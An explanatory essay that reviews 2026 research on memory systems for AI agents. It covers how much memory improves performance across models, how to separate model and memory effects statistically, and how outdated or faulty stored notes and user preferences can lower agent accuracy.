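Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (September 2025) reports that combining the memory tool with context editing, which clears old tool results, improved performance on search tasks by 39%. Context editing alone improved it by 29%. Adding the memory tool to an agent that already had context editing therefore raised performance by only about 8% (139/129 − 1).

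Even the 8% is uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't give the baseline score or the number of tasks and runs. If the baseline agent solved 40 of 100 tasks, context editing would have brought it to about 52 and the memory tool to about 56, and a difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance.

Without a result for the memory tool alone, it is also unclear how much the two features overlap. If the tool had improved performance by 35% for an agent without context editing, for example, it would have added only 8% for an agent that already had it. In a separate web search test, context editing alone cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks they would otherwise have failed when the context window filled up. The memory tool may have helped in the same way, by moving text out of the window, rather than by preserving lessons from earlier tasks.

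### Three models and four memory conditions

A factorial experiment avoids such gaps by testing every combination. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) tested each of three models with three memory systems and a stateless baseline. Besides Mem0, the memory systems were Hindsight, which stores information and reflects on it, and Acontext, which turns records of past sessions into descriptions of reusable skills.

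The 40 tasks come from the shopping section of MemoryArena. Each has six steps, and later steps can depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent might choose a camera in the first step and need a lens that fits it in the third. At every step, the harness sends the current question to the memory system, which returns up to three records. The model receives those records, some fixed background and the question, but nothing else from earlier steps. The harness then stores the question and the model's answer. Waseem and colleagues ran every combination three times, 1,440 runs in total, and scored each run by the share of the six steps the agent completed.

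| Model | Stateless | Mem0 | Hindsight | Acontext |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.178 | 0.343 (+0.165) | 0.303 (+0.125) | 0.204 (+0.026) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.306 | 0.378 (+0.072) | 0.375 (+0.069) | 0.344 (+0.039) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.229 | 0.228 (−0.001) | 0.256 (+0.026) | 0.233 (+0.004) |

With Mem0, GPT-5.5 completed about two steps per task instead of one. Opus 4.8 gained less than half a step, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did not reliably improve with any of the memory systems. Agents with Mem0 finished all six steps in 1.4% of runs, and agents without memory never did.

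Opus scored highest without memory, but GPT-5.5 gained more from Mem0 in points, as a percentage of its starting score (93% against 24%) and as a share of headroom (20% against 10%). In the Slay the Spire results, the comparison depended on the measure. A low starting score doesn't guarantee a large gain, since Gemini also started below Opus but gained nothing from Mem0.

An unluckily low baseline for GPT-5.5 probably accounts for little of the 0.165. All three of the model's gains are measured from the same baseline, so a low one would have inflated them equally, and the gain from Acontext was only 0.026.

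The scores at each step also fit the idea that stored information was responsible. At the first step, when there is nothing to remember, the agents with Mem0 and Hindsight did no better than the baseline, but at the second step their average grader scores were 0.10 and 0.14 higher. Acontext supplies two built-in skill descriptions even at the first step, and these made no reliable difference, so merely adding text to the prompt didn't help.

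### Testing whether the gains differ

With three models and four conditions, there are several interactions to consider at once. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares models and harnesses on medical tasks, provides a convenient way to write them. The mean score of model m with harness h is

y(m, h) = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m, h),

where μ is the overall mean, α(m) is how far the model's average is above or below it, and β(h) is the same for the harness. The last term, γ(m, h), is whatever the other three fail to predict, and it is the interaction.

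In the shopping experiment, the overall mean is 0.281. GPT-5.5's average is 0.024 below it, and Mem0's is 0.035 above it. If Mem0 helped every model equally, GPT-5.5 with Mem0 would score about 0.292. It scored 0.343, which is 0.051 higher. Gemini with Mem0 scored 0.043 lower than the same calculation predicts.

Some differences of this kind will appear by chance. Waseem and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which produces a number, F, by comparing the size of these differences with how much they vary from task to task. F should be close to 1 if each memory system helps every model equally. They report F(6, 234) = 4.19, with p = 0.0018. The numbers in brackets are the degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of models, conditions and tasks. The p-value means that if each system did help every model equally, results at least this uneven would occur in about two of every 1,000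 such experiments.

This is strong evidence that the gain depends on the model, but nearly all of that evidence comes from GPT-5.5. Without GPT-5.5, p rises to 0.232. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that memory helps Opus more than Gemini, even though Opus's gain with Mem0 is statistically significant and Gemini's isn't. The difference between a result just inside the significance threshold and one well outside it can still be small enough to be due to chance.

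Waseem and colleagues also tested each of the nine gains in the table separately. If memory did nothing and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. They therefore applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, the next by eight, and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than an earlier one to match it. For Opus with Hindsight, the published effect size implies an uncorrected p-value of about 0.008. This is the fourth smallest, so the correction multiplies it by six, giving 0.04996. The result is barely significant and is weak evidence of a gain. The adjusted p-value for GPT-5.5 with Mem0 is still below 0.001.

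The gain of 0.125 for GPT-5.5 with Hindsight may not reflect how Hindsight normally works, because the harness switched at least once in every run to a simple word-matching search. Waseem and colleagues contradict themselves about Acontext's average gain of 0.023 across the three models, reporting a corrected p-value of 0.0125 but elsewhere describing the gain as not significant.

### Why the combinations have to overlap

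*Model or Scaffold?* (2026), an analysis of leaderboards for programming agents, shows the value of testing every combination ("scaffold" is another word for harness). Across all the runs on one leaderboard, SWE-bench Verified, harnesses seemed to account for 38% of the variation in ability. But most of those runs used a model and a harness that appeared in no other run, so their effects couldn't be separated. Where the same models appeared in several harnesses, the model accounted for 81% to 91% of the variation, the harness for 5% to 14%, and the particular pair for 4% to 5%.

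These shares concern whole harnesses, and memory is one part of a harness. They also depend on which models are on the leaderboard. Adding a few very weak models would increase the model's share without making any harness less useful.

Even the shopping experiment doesn't completely separate the model from the memory. The harness stores something after every step, and GPT-4o-mini does the internal processing for all three memory systems. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't test how well the models choose what to record, which is the skill that improved most between generations in Anthropic's database test. The stored records also contain each model's own answers. The models get no feedback, so one that chooses the wrong camera carries the mistake into later steps. Opus with Mem0 and GPT-5.5 with Mem0 therefore had the same memory system with different contents.

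GPT-4o-mini also graded the answers. It might favour GPT-5.5, which comes from the same company, but that would raise GPT-5.5's scores both with and without memory, so it would have little effect on the measured gain. A bigger limitation is that none of the agents tested kept the whole conversation. Keeping the full history scored higher than Mem0 on CL-Bench with all three of the newer models that Xiao and colleagues tested, so some of these gains might be possible without a memory system.

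Acontext retrieved more records per task than Mem0 (14.7 versus 11.4), but the harness classified 15% of Acontext's records as used, compared with 84% of Mem0's. This classification is only a rough guide because it relies partly on shared words. Acontext may also have been at a disadvantage because Waseem and colleagues emptied the memory before every task, which left it little history to derive a skill from.

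### Writing, retrieving and acting in live markets

*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured the stages of memory separately by having agents trade with imaginary money at real prices. From April 13 to May 13, 2026, each of five models managed one account with memory and one without. Every four hours, each agent could study the market and trade six cryptocurrencies and 17 American stocks.

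The memory started empty. The agent could save entries that described a condition, what happened under it and a rule for the future, and it could search them later. The harness ranked the entries by

score = 0.8 × similarity + 0.2 × 0.5^(d/7),

where similarity is how closely an entry matches the agent's query and d is the entry's age in days. The bonus for being recent therefore halves every week. A week-old entry with a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.66, slightly less than a new one with a similarity of 0.60, which scores 0.68.

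Three language models graded how general, informative and varied the entries were. They also graded the agent on whether it searched its memory at the right time and whether what it found affected its reasoning or trades.

| Model | Searches | Entries stored | Quality of entries | Quality of use | Return with memory | Return without |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 332 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.76 | +1.99% | +3.45% |
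| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 712 | 41 | 0.94 | 0.68 | +1.78% | −0.12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 319 | 93 | 0.94 | 0.50 | +2.14% | +3.46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 291 | 12 | 0.76 | 0.86 | +0.84% | −2.07% |
| Qwen3-Max | 415 | 11 | 0.88 | 0.74 | +0.33% | +6.83% |

Gemini wrote the most entries, and they were good, but it made the least use of them. Grok made the best use of its entries, though it wrote few and they were worse than Gemini's. All three graders ranked Grok first and Gemini last for use. Their agreement is reassuring because the graders were versions of three of the competing models and could have favored their own.

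GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times, but the memory held only one entry, so the search count alone would make it look more active than it was. For cryptocurrencies, its rule was roughly to avoid buying when Bitcoin or Ether is near a recent high and other signs suggest the price has risen too fast. The rule never went out of date because a "recent high" moves with the price, and in 88% of the decisions that Zhao and colleagues analysed, the agent found nothing new worth saving.

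Good use of memory didn't reliably lead to higher returns. Only DeepSeek and Grok earned more with memory than without it. On average, the accounts with memory gained 1.4% and those without gained 2.3%.

Zhao and colleagues emphasise risk instead. In all five pairs, the account with memory lost less in its worst 5% of intervals, and in four its largest fall from a peak was smaller. But an agent can reduce its losses by investing less. DeepSeek's account with memory never fell more than 0.13% from its peak in a month of trading, which suggests it held mostly cash or took very small positions. Memory may have led the agents to take less risk without improving their ability to assess it. Comparing how much money each account had invested would help to distinguish greater caution from better risk assessment.

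Each model had only one account per condition, so a few lucky trades could decide any comparison of returns. Five improvements out of five would happen by chance about once in 32 experiments, or once in 16 if five declines would have been equally notable. These odds also assume that the pairs were independent, but all of them traded in the same markets during the same month.

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether memory became more useful as it grew. Relative to their accounts without memory, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok did better from April 23 onward than over the full month, while GPT-5.4, whose memory didn't grow, did worse. Qwen's disadvantage also shrank, from 6.50 to 4.85 percentage points, but because the later period has only about 20 days, its disadvantage per day grew slightly.

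### Exchanging notes between models

An agent's notes and its ability to use them normally come from the same model. To separate them, experimenters can have two models read each other's notes as well as their own. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) does this with a Llama and a Qwen model on a synthetic task:

| | Llama's notes | Qwen's notes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama answers | 37.6% | 47.5% |
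| Qwen answers | 33.9% | 47.2% |

When each model reads its own notes, Qwen beats Llama by nearly 10 percentage points. When both read Qwen's notes, they are level, and when both read Llama's, Llama is slightly ahead. Qwen's advantage on this task therefore came from writing better notes, which a test of each model with only its own notes would not have shown. Averaging the effects of swapping notes would also be misleading, because Llama's gain of 9.9 points with Qwen's notes and Qwen's loss of 13.3 with Llama's nearly cancel out.

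The format of the notes matters too. When the models stored facts in a fixed structure instead of free text, changing which model wrote the notes changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But that structure suited the synthetic task unusually well, and the models read it by a different method.

Results from other exchanges are less one-sided. In the programming tests in *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek V3.2 all did better with another model's notes than with none, but best with their own. A model's own notes may be easier for it to use, perhaps because they describe the way it already works. If so, the quality of a note depends partly on which model uses it.

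A reader can also fail to benefit from another model's notes because they contain nothing it needs. *Learning on the Job* (2026) therefore separately examines tasks that the reader never solved in four attempts without memory but that the writer solved at least once. On those tasks, the notes should contain something useful to the reader. But this group can be very small, with 49 tasks for one of the two readers and only seven for the other.

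### Training a model to use fixed notes

An experimenter can also keep the notes fixed and improve the model that reads them. The company Engram did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) reports that training raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points with the same notes, prompt and harness.

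Engram used three collections of documents: those of an invented law firm, the data warehouse of an invented office-supplies business, and a copy of Engram's own workspace. A separate agent running Claude models wrote the notes. The agents in training, which used Qwen 3.8 27B or GLM-5.3-Flash, only read them. In Engram's illustration, a new engineer asks which setup instructions to follow. The agent learns from a note that one guide has replaced another, then opens the newer guide to check the details before answering. The reward combined accuracy with a penalty for cost, so the agent had a reason to learn which files it could skip.

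The baseline is strong because the untrained agent already had the notes and a prompt that software had optimised for it. Engram also used different questions for training and testing. After training, the small models outperformed frontier models that had the same notes.

But the gain of 7 to 20 points compares two agents that both have notes, so it can include improvements that have nothing to do with them. Training on questions about one law firm could teach a model how the firm names its files, how to search them efficiently or what graders expect in an answer. These would help an agent with an empty notes folder too. To isolate skill at using notes, an experimenter has to compare the memory gain before and after training:

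improvement in using notes = G(trained model) − G(untrained model).

This is the same interaction as before, with two versions of one model in place of two different models.

Engram presents evidence that the model didn't simply memorise the notes. A model trained on the first version still beat the untrained one after 23 million tokens of edits. But it could have learned the layout of the workspace, much of which presumably stayed the same.

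Engram has a commercial interest in this result. It sells an agent service for large workspaces and trains models on customers' information, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*. It also helped build the law-firm benchmark, which contains 9,288 files and 250 tasks and is described in *LAB* (Pereyra and Grupen, 2026). Outsiders can repeat the experiment on that benchmark, but not on Engram's private workspace. Engram tested on only 125 of the law-firm questions, so a 20-point gain would be hard to attribute to luck, but a 7-point gain would be much less certain.

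### Training a model to manage its own notes

*AutoMem* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford paper, tried to improve how a model writes to its memory as well as how it reads from it. It gave Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, a directory of files to use while playing three games. Crafter is about survival and crafting, MiniHack is a set of short puzzles and fights, and NetHack is a long and very difficult dungeon game. After each move the model decides what to record, and before the next it decides what to look up.

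The team improved this agent in two stages. First, Claude Opus 4.6 read complete game records, looked for mistakes in how the agent used memory, and rewrote the harness. Then Claude Opus 4.7 selected examples of good memory decisions from the small model's games, and the team trained a copy of the small model on them. This copy handled the notes while the original model chose the moves.

| Agent | Crafter | MiniHack | NetHack |
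|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recent moves only, no files | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.00% |
| Files, original harness | 25.0% | 7.5% | 0.42% |
| Files, rewritten harness | 47.3% | 27.5% | 1.57% |
| Files, rewritten harness and training | 51.4% | 30.0% | 1.85% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that improving memory alone raised performance by a factor of two to four and brought a small model close to Claude Opus 4.5. The final scores are much higher than the original ones, but crediting memory alone isn't justified.

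Between 80% and 89% of the improvement came from the rewritten harness, and many of the changes have little to do with remembering. For Crafter, Opus 4.6 added the rules for making each item and a checklist of the 22 achievements that determine the score. It also made the harness block impossible actions. For MiniHack, it told the agent to head for the staircase when it was visible. For NetHack, where depth is part of the score, it told the agent to go down any stairs it reached.

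Other changes do concern memory. In NetHack, the original agent kept adding entries to one map file, often several for the same square. The new harness keeps one entry per square and overwrites it. The experiment doesn't show how much this contributed, because no agent was given the new rules and hints without the files. The comparison with Opus 4.5 is also uneven, because the small model used a rulebook and software written by a stronger Claude model, while Opus 4.5's scores come from a public leaderboard with an ordinary harness.

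The effect of training the memory model is easier to isolate, but it is small. In MiniHack, training added one success in 40 games. The gains in Crafter and NetHack are also smaller than their standard errors. After training, the model searched its notes much more often before writing, going from 4.7 writes per search to 1.3 in NetHack. It is still uncertain whether this made it a better player.

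The final scores are probably also somewhat too high. Wu and colleagues kept a new version of the harness only if it did better on the same fixed set of games they used for the final results, so some versions will have passed because they suited those games or were lucky. The team could check this by running the finished agents on new games.

The files also start empty in every game. So AutoMem tests note-taking within a long task, not persistent memory, though the skill should be useful for both.

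A model's existing behavior also affects what it can learn about memory. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) compares a model managing memory through ordinary file commands with one using six special memory tools. The model used the file commands correctly from early in training. It rarely produced a valid call to the special tools, so reinforcement learning had almost no successful attempts to build on. A disappointing training result may therefore reflect an unfamiliar interface more than a lack of ability.

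### Whether the gain belongs to the memory or the model

In the shopping experiment, GPT-5.5 without memory scored 0.178 and Opus 4.8 with Mem0 scored 0.378. A company that moved from one to the other could divide the improvement of 0.200 in two ways:

| Order of changes | Credited to the model | Credited to Mem0 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Change the model, then add Mem0 | 0.128 | 0.072 |
| Add Mem0, then change the model | 0.035 | 0.165 |

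Memory accounts for about a third of the improvement if the model and the memory system are changed in one order, and more than four fifths if they are changed in the other. Both calculations are correct. The gains they attribute to memory differ by 0.093, which is the interaction between the model and the memory system, and further measurement can't assign it to either one.

Using all 12 average scores doesn't solve the problem. The model accounts for about 57% of the variation among them, the memory system for 26%, and the interaction between the two for 17%, some of which will be chance. *MedicalHarness* defines a "harness share" that includes the interaction, which would make memory's share 43%. It would be just as reasonable to include the interaction in the model's share, which would then be 74%. The two shares add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

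The benefit of a memory system may not be the sum of what its parts contribute separately, either. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) separates the advice an agent retrieves from the steps it takes because of that advice. In several tests, an agent with only one of these did worse than an agent without memory, while an agent with both did better.

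Deleting the notes removes the gain, which is an argument for crediting the memory. The argument for crediting the model is that the same system didn't help Gemini, and that Engram's agents improved without any change to their notes. Both arguments can be right, because a gain can require both good notes and a model that can use them. An experiment can then measure the effect of changing either one, but it can't attribute the gain to one of them alone.

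Whether skill at using notes is part of a model's general capability is a more useful question because experiments can answer it. If training on one company's notes also helped a model use another company's, that skill would reasonably count as a general ability. If it helped only with the original company, the weights would mainly have stored knowledge of that workspace. Wu and colleagues trained a separate memory model for each of three games and leave open whether one model could serve them all. Engram's trained models could still use edited notes, but those notes described the same organisation. A stronger test would be to train a model on the law firm's notes and then measure its memory gain at the office-supplies business.

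## When stored experience lowers performance

A memory gain can be negative, because stored experience can make an agent repeat an earlier mistake, rely on a fact that has changed, or consider something irrelevant. If the customer service agent once wrongly told a customer that the shop doesn't exchange sale items and saved that as a rule, it will repeat the error to every customer who asks. If the company raises its limit for automatic refunds from $50 to $100, an agent relying on a note of the old limit will send an $80 refund to a manager unnecessarily. And if a customer asks which of two kettles uses less electricity, a note that she prefers the more expensive brand may influence an answer that should depend only on the specifications. Without the notes, the agent would have to work out each answer again, which takes effort but gives it another chance to get it right.

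### Raw records against inferred advice

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compares agents that save records of what they did with agents that save advice they infer from those records. It tests three models on three benchmarks, making nine settings. ALFWorld has text-based household tasks, such as heating an egg and putting it on the table. In WebShop, the agent looks for a product that fits a customer's instructions, and in ScienceWorld it does elementary science experiments. The models are Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B-it, which anyone can download but are much weaker than the best models.

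In each setting, the agent worked through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, updating its memory as it went. Wang and colleagues then froze the memory and tested the agent on held-out tasks. The table gives the percentage of held-out tasks it solved. Each model's figures are averages over the three benchmarks, calculated from the published results.

| Condition | What it stores | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | All nine settings |
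|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ReAct | Nothing | 24.0 | 44.5 | 53.4 | 40.6 |
| Reflexion | Written reflections on past attempts | 38.3 | 56.2 | 64.2 | 52.9 |
| Trajectory memory | Full records of attempts and their outcomes | 35.6 | 59.6 | 65.2 | 53.5 |
| Abstraction memory | Rules, summaries and skills inferred from the records | 33.0 | 52.3 | 61.6 | 49.0 |
| Joint memory | Both records and advice | 25.3 | 55.1 | 67.6 | 49.3 |
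| Anti-persistence | Records and outcomes, but no advice | 43.9 | 67.5 | 68.2 | 59.9 |

Every kind of memory beat having none on average, despite the paper's title. Adding advice to the records lowered the average from 53.5% to 49.3%, so on average more memory hurt only in comparison with a smaller memory. Results rarely fell below the no-memory baseline, but the drop could be severe. ExpeL, an older method that also saves general rules, cut Llama's success rate on ALFWorld from 29.3% to 7.2%.

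Inferred advice did worse than raw records in seven of the nine settings. When a model condenses an attempt into a rule, it may drop the condition that made the rule work. A raw record includes both the situation and the action, so the agent can check whether the earlier task is similar to the current one. In joint memory, advice may also displace useful records, because the agent can retrieve only a limited amount for each task.

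This problem may be smaller for better models. Adding advice to the records lowered Llama's score by 10 percentage points and Qwen's by about 5, but raised the score of Gemma, the strongest of the three, by 2. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the average result shouldn't be applied to frontier models without testing them.

### How a mistake can outlive its note

Wang and colleagues suggest that an error saved in memory can lead an agent to save similar errors later. Suppose an agent saves the wrong rule that the microwave is usually inside a cabinet. When its next task is to heat an egg, it opens every cabinet, then finds the microwave on the counter and heats the egg. The new record shows a successful attempt that began with a search of the cabinets. A model looking for lessons in that record may write a new rule recommending the same search. Deleting the original rule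 would then leave the record and the new rule in place.

The evidence that harmful advice in memory leads to more harmful advice is suggestive at best. Wang and colleagues flagged a piece of advice as harmful if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than agents that didn't. In most of the six settings they studied, advice was more likely to be flagged if it came from records that earlier flagged advice could have influenced. The largest difference was 55 percentage points. But agents may retrieve some advice mainly on hard tasks, which would make it look harmful even if it isn't.

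In a more direct test, Qwen was given correct or deliberately wrong advice on 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. It solved 23% of the tasks without advice, 40% with correct advice and 20% with wrong advice. Correct advice thus helped it solve about five more tasks, while wrong advice led to about one fewer, a difference that could easily be chance. If most wrong rules do this little harm the first time they are used, larger losses would have to come from using them repeatedly or from losing the better information they displace.

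### Discarding the advice after each task

Anti-persistence tries to get the benefit of advice without storing it. Before each task, the agent chooses whether to read old records directly or have a model turn them into patterns to imitate, an overall plan, or warnings about past failures. It usually picks the option with the highest value of

score = r + 0.5 × √(ln N / n),

where N is the number of similar earlier tasks it looks up, n is how many of them used that option, and r is the option's average reward on them, with a small deduction for the extra model call. The second term encourages the agent to try options it has rarely used.

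In an example that Wang and colleagues constructed, the agent has to heat an egg and looks up ten similar tasks. Two of them used warnings, with an average reward of 0.65, so using a warning scores 0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19, the highest of the four options. One of the failed records shows an agent trying to heat a tomato it hadn't picked up, so the model writes a warning not to heat anything the agent isn't holding. After the task, the agent saves the new record and its outcome and deletes the warning.

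The best evidence for deleting it comes from an ablation in which the same system kept its advice for later tasks:

| Model and benchmark | Advice discarded | Advice kept |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Writing new advice didn't noticeably increase the number of model calls. The agent averaged 9.3 calls per task, compared with 9.5 for trajectory memory, because it often used the records directly and sometimes finished sooner.

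Discarding all advice also discards good advice, so choosing more accurately what to keep might improve performance further. When GPT-5.5 checked each new skill before Qwen's abstraction memory stored it, success on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved skills to anti-persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%. Apparently, even advice that a strong model approves can lower performance. Anti-persistence also doesn't eliminate error reproduction, because bad temporary advice can still shape a record that the agent reads later.

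### Stronger models rewriting their lessons

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* provides evidence from stronger models. GPT-5.4 first solved a set of 19 ARC-style puzzles without memory. It then wrote lessons from the correct solutions to those same puzzles, revising its memory after each one. By the tenth round, it could solve only about half of the puzzles. When it wrote lessons from all the solutions in a single pass, it still solved all 19, so the repeated revision must have caused most of the decline.

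The experimenters also varied how GPT-5.4 could update its memory. The model scored 43.2% when it rewrote old lessons, 70.0% when it could only add new ones without seeing the old ones, and 76.6% when it kept the raw solutions. These results support Asawa's suspicion that models rely too heavily on notes they have already written. An error in an early lesson can affect how the model interprets the next puzzle and carry over into the lesson it writes about that puzzle.

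Agents with full control over their memory also got worse after an initial improvement:

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Only Sonnet 5 finished above its baseline. Some of each decline from the peak is probably luck, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the agent's ability at that point. An inflated peak can't explain why GPT-5.5 finished 10 percentage points below its score without memory, although a few puzzles could account for much of that gap. These models are older than those that improved with practice at Earthborne Rangers, so the latest models may maintain their lessons better.

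### Facts that have changed

A note that was correct when the agent wrote it can later become harmful. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) ran the test of outdated notes that Bronsdon describes. Each run has 160 tasks in four phases of 40, and the agent has to choose the right tool for each type of task. In the third phase, the right tool changes without warning. Over 50 runs, the agent with append-only memory, which never removes anything, succeeded on 21% of the tasks in that phase, compared with 31% for the agent without memory.

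Replacing old notes with newer ones didn't help, because the agent saved only choices that had worked. While it followed the outdated note, it never succeeded, so it had nothing newer to save.

Zhou and colleagues compare the errors caused by outdated notes with the benefit, b, of notes that are still correct. If an outdated note reaches the prompt with probability ξ and the agent then follows it with probability η, the note causes errors in at least a share ξη of tasks. Memory lowers performance if this share exceeds b. For example, if the agent sees an outdated note on 80% of tasks and follows it half the time, the correct notes have to raise performance by at least 40 percentage points to offset the errors.

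Their remedy, TEPA, files each note under a key, such as the type of task, and counts the evidence for and against it. With s successes and f failures, the estimated chance that the note is still valid is

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

TEPA revokes a note if its estimated success rate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. Under that rule alone, a note that had worked 40 times would stay in use through another 94 failures, so TEPA also revokes notes that have mostly failed recently. Revoked notes go into an archive that people can check but the agent no longer sees. TEPA succeeded on 95% of the 40 tasks after the change, failing about two while it gathered evidence.

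The agent in this test was a simple program rather than a language model. The result therefore shows how much outdated notes harm an agent that follows them, but not how often a language model would follow them. A capable model might see the tool fail and try another.

Zhou and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, to answer questions about facts that had changed. It scored 58% with append-only memory and 89% with either TEPA or a simpler method that keeps the newest fact. TEPA did worse than append-only memory when answers required combining several facts (4% versus 8%) and when the history was very long (0% versus 35%). In a simulated test with changing user preferences, TEPA removed the harm from stored experience but did no better overall than an agent without memory.

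Information can be useful even when it is no longer current. *AMBER* (2026) tested web agents on long tasks and found that, after the environment rejected an action, an agent with append-only memory repeated it 1.29 times on average. An agent that overwrote its memory repeated it 1.95 times, partly because it often erased the error message. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) recommends overwriting for facts such as addresses and schedules, because an agent that sees both the old and new versions may choose the old one. An agent probably needs to replace an old address but keep the record of a failed action.

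Neither approach helps if the agent gets no sign that a fact has changed. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) points out that the agent can then find out only by checking the real environment before it acts. Checking every fact would use up much of the effort that memory saves, so checking makes most sense before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a payment.

### Preferences that affect factual answers

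Irrelevant memories are hard to filter out because they can be on the same subject as the user's question. In *What to Admit and How to Present*, Liu and Ding (2026) give the example of a user who has owned bitcoin since 2013. If the user asks how to buy bitcoin, the assistant can use that fact to skip the basics. But if the user asks what to invest in, the fact is background information, not evidence that bitcoin is a good investment.

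Liu and Ding tested whether stored preferences change a model's answers to 300 questions that have objectively correct answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell from 75.3% without memory to 56.2% when the harness inserted the retrieved memories word for word.

They then added a filter. A model splits each memory into parts and labels them, and fixed rules decide which parts may enter the prompt. For example, "I prefer brand A because its battery lasts longest" contains a preference and an unverified claim about batteries. With the filter, accuracy returned to 75.9%, about the same as without memory.

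Part of this recovery came from showing the model fewer memories. In a separate comparison, the model adopted the user's misconception on 23.3% of questions with the filter and on 31.7% with the same number of memories chosen at random. When the harness chose the memories most relevant to the question, the rate was 44.3%, close to the 45.2% with all of them. A relevance search finds the misleading preferences because they are on topic.

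Switching memory off isn't a good general solution. On another set of questions, where a good answer had to reflect the user's preference, the model got 66.3% right with unfiltered memories, 60.3% with the filter and 1.0% without memory. The filter also helped only slightly when a stored claim contradicted evidence in the prompt. In those cases, the memories misled the model 91.7% of the time without the filter and 84.0% with it.

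Liu and Ding turned off DeepSeek's reasoning for all of these tests, and a model that reasons before answering might resist misleading memories better. Results also vary widely between models. In a test of whether memories intrude on unrelated subjects, the failure rate ranged from 9.5% for MiniMax-M3 to 64% for GPT-OSS-120B.

Bad advice may also influence an agent more than good advice does. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) reports that when web agents had no strong plan of their own, they adopted conflicting advice 25 to 41 percentage points more often than helpful advice. The helpful advice often recommended what the agent would have done anyway, so it had less to change.

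### Large stores with small gains

Even when memory does no overall harm, it can add little benefit for its size. In *Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing*, Wu and You (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs that draw 668 characters and character parts, starting with the simplest. Experience should help with this task because complex characters reuse simpler parts. The agent saw a picture of each character or part, and a person graded the drawings without knowing which condition they came from.

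Three of the five conditions are no memory, free-form notes, and notes with a library of reusable drawing code. The table shows how many first attempts succeeded. The counts for the two parts of the sequence are calculated from the published results.

| Memory | All 668 items | First 368 | Last 300 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 219 (32.8%) | 174 | 45 |
| Notes | 250 (37.4%) | 200 | 50 |
| Notes and code | 238 (35.6%) | 172 | 66 |

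Notes alone raised the success rate by 4.6 percentage points, a gain unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). Notes with code raised it by 2.8 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.129). By the end, the notes-only memory had grown to 5,111 lines and the code library to 251 functions. The notes kept growing throughout, but they led to 26 extra successes in the first 368 items and only five in the last 300.

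The code library showed the opposite pattern, with no benefit at first and 21 extra successes later. It may have become more useful as the characters became more complex. But the agent had to reuse saved functions until item 350, when Wu and You dropped that requirement after noticing that the agent deferred to faulty ones. The improvement appears just after this change, so the freedom to ignore its memory may have helped the agent as much as a larger library did.

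The other two conditions did much better, at 49.7% and 53.7%, mostly because they had the coordinates of the strokes in each character they had to draw. One group, which stored its knowledge as positions on a grid, had received the coordinates through a setup error. Wu and You discovered this late in the experiment and added a fifth group with the code library and the same coordinates. On the last 250 items, the coordinates raised the success rate with the code library from 22.8% to 47.2%. If the researchers had missed the error, they would have attributed the grid group's large improvement to its memory.

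Memory may also add little when it repeats information an agent already has. In *Agentics*, the developer theahura (2026) reports no benefit from letting coding agents search transcripts of past sessions when they already had detailed documentation and explanations of earlier code changes. The searches mostly returned the same information, along with ideas the agents had previously decided weren't worth recording.

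This is an informal report without published data, and theahura's company sells agent products. But the company had built a product around stored transcripts, so the finding went against its interest. The finding is also consistent with the success of full histories in CL-Bench, where the agents had no documentation to consult. Removing the documentation and then testing the programming agents with and without transcripts would show whether the transcripts contain nothing useful or only repeat what the agents can read elsewhere.

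## Conversation recall tests

The experiments so far mostly gave agents tasks, such as winning a game or fixing software. The most common kind of memory test is simpler, with a researcher giving a system a long series of past conversations and then asking questions about them.

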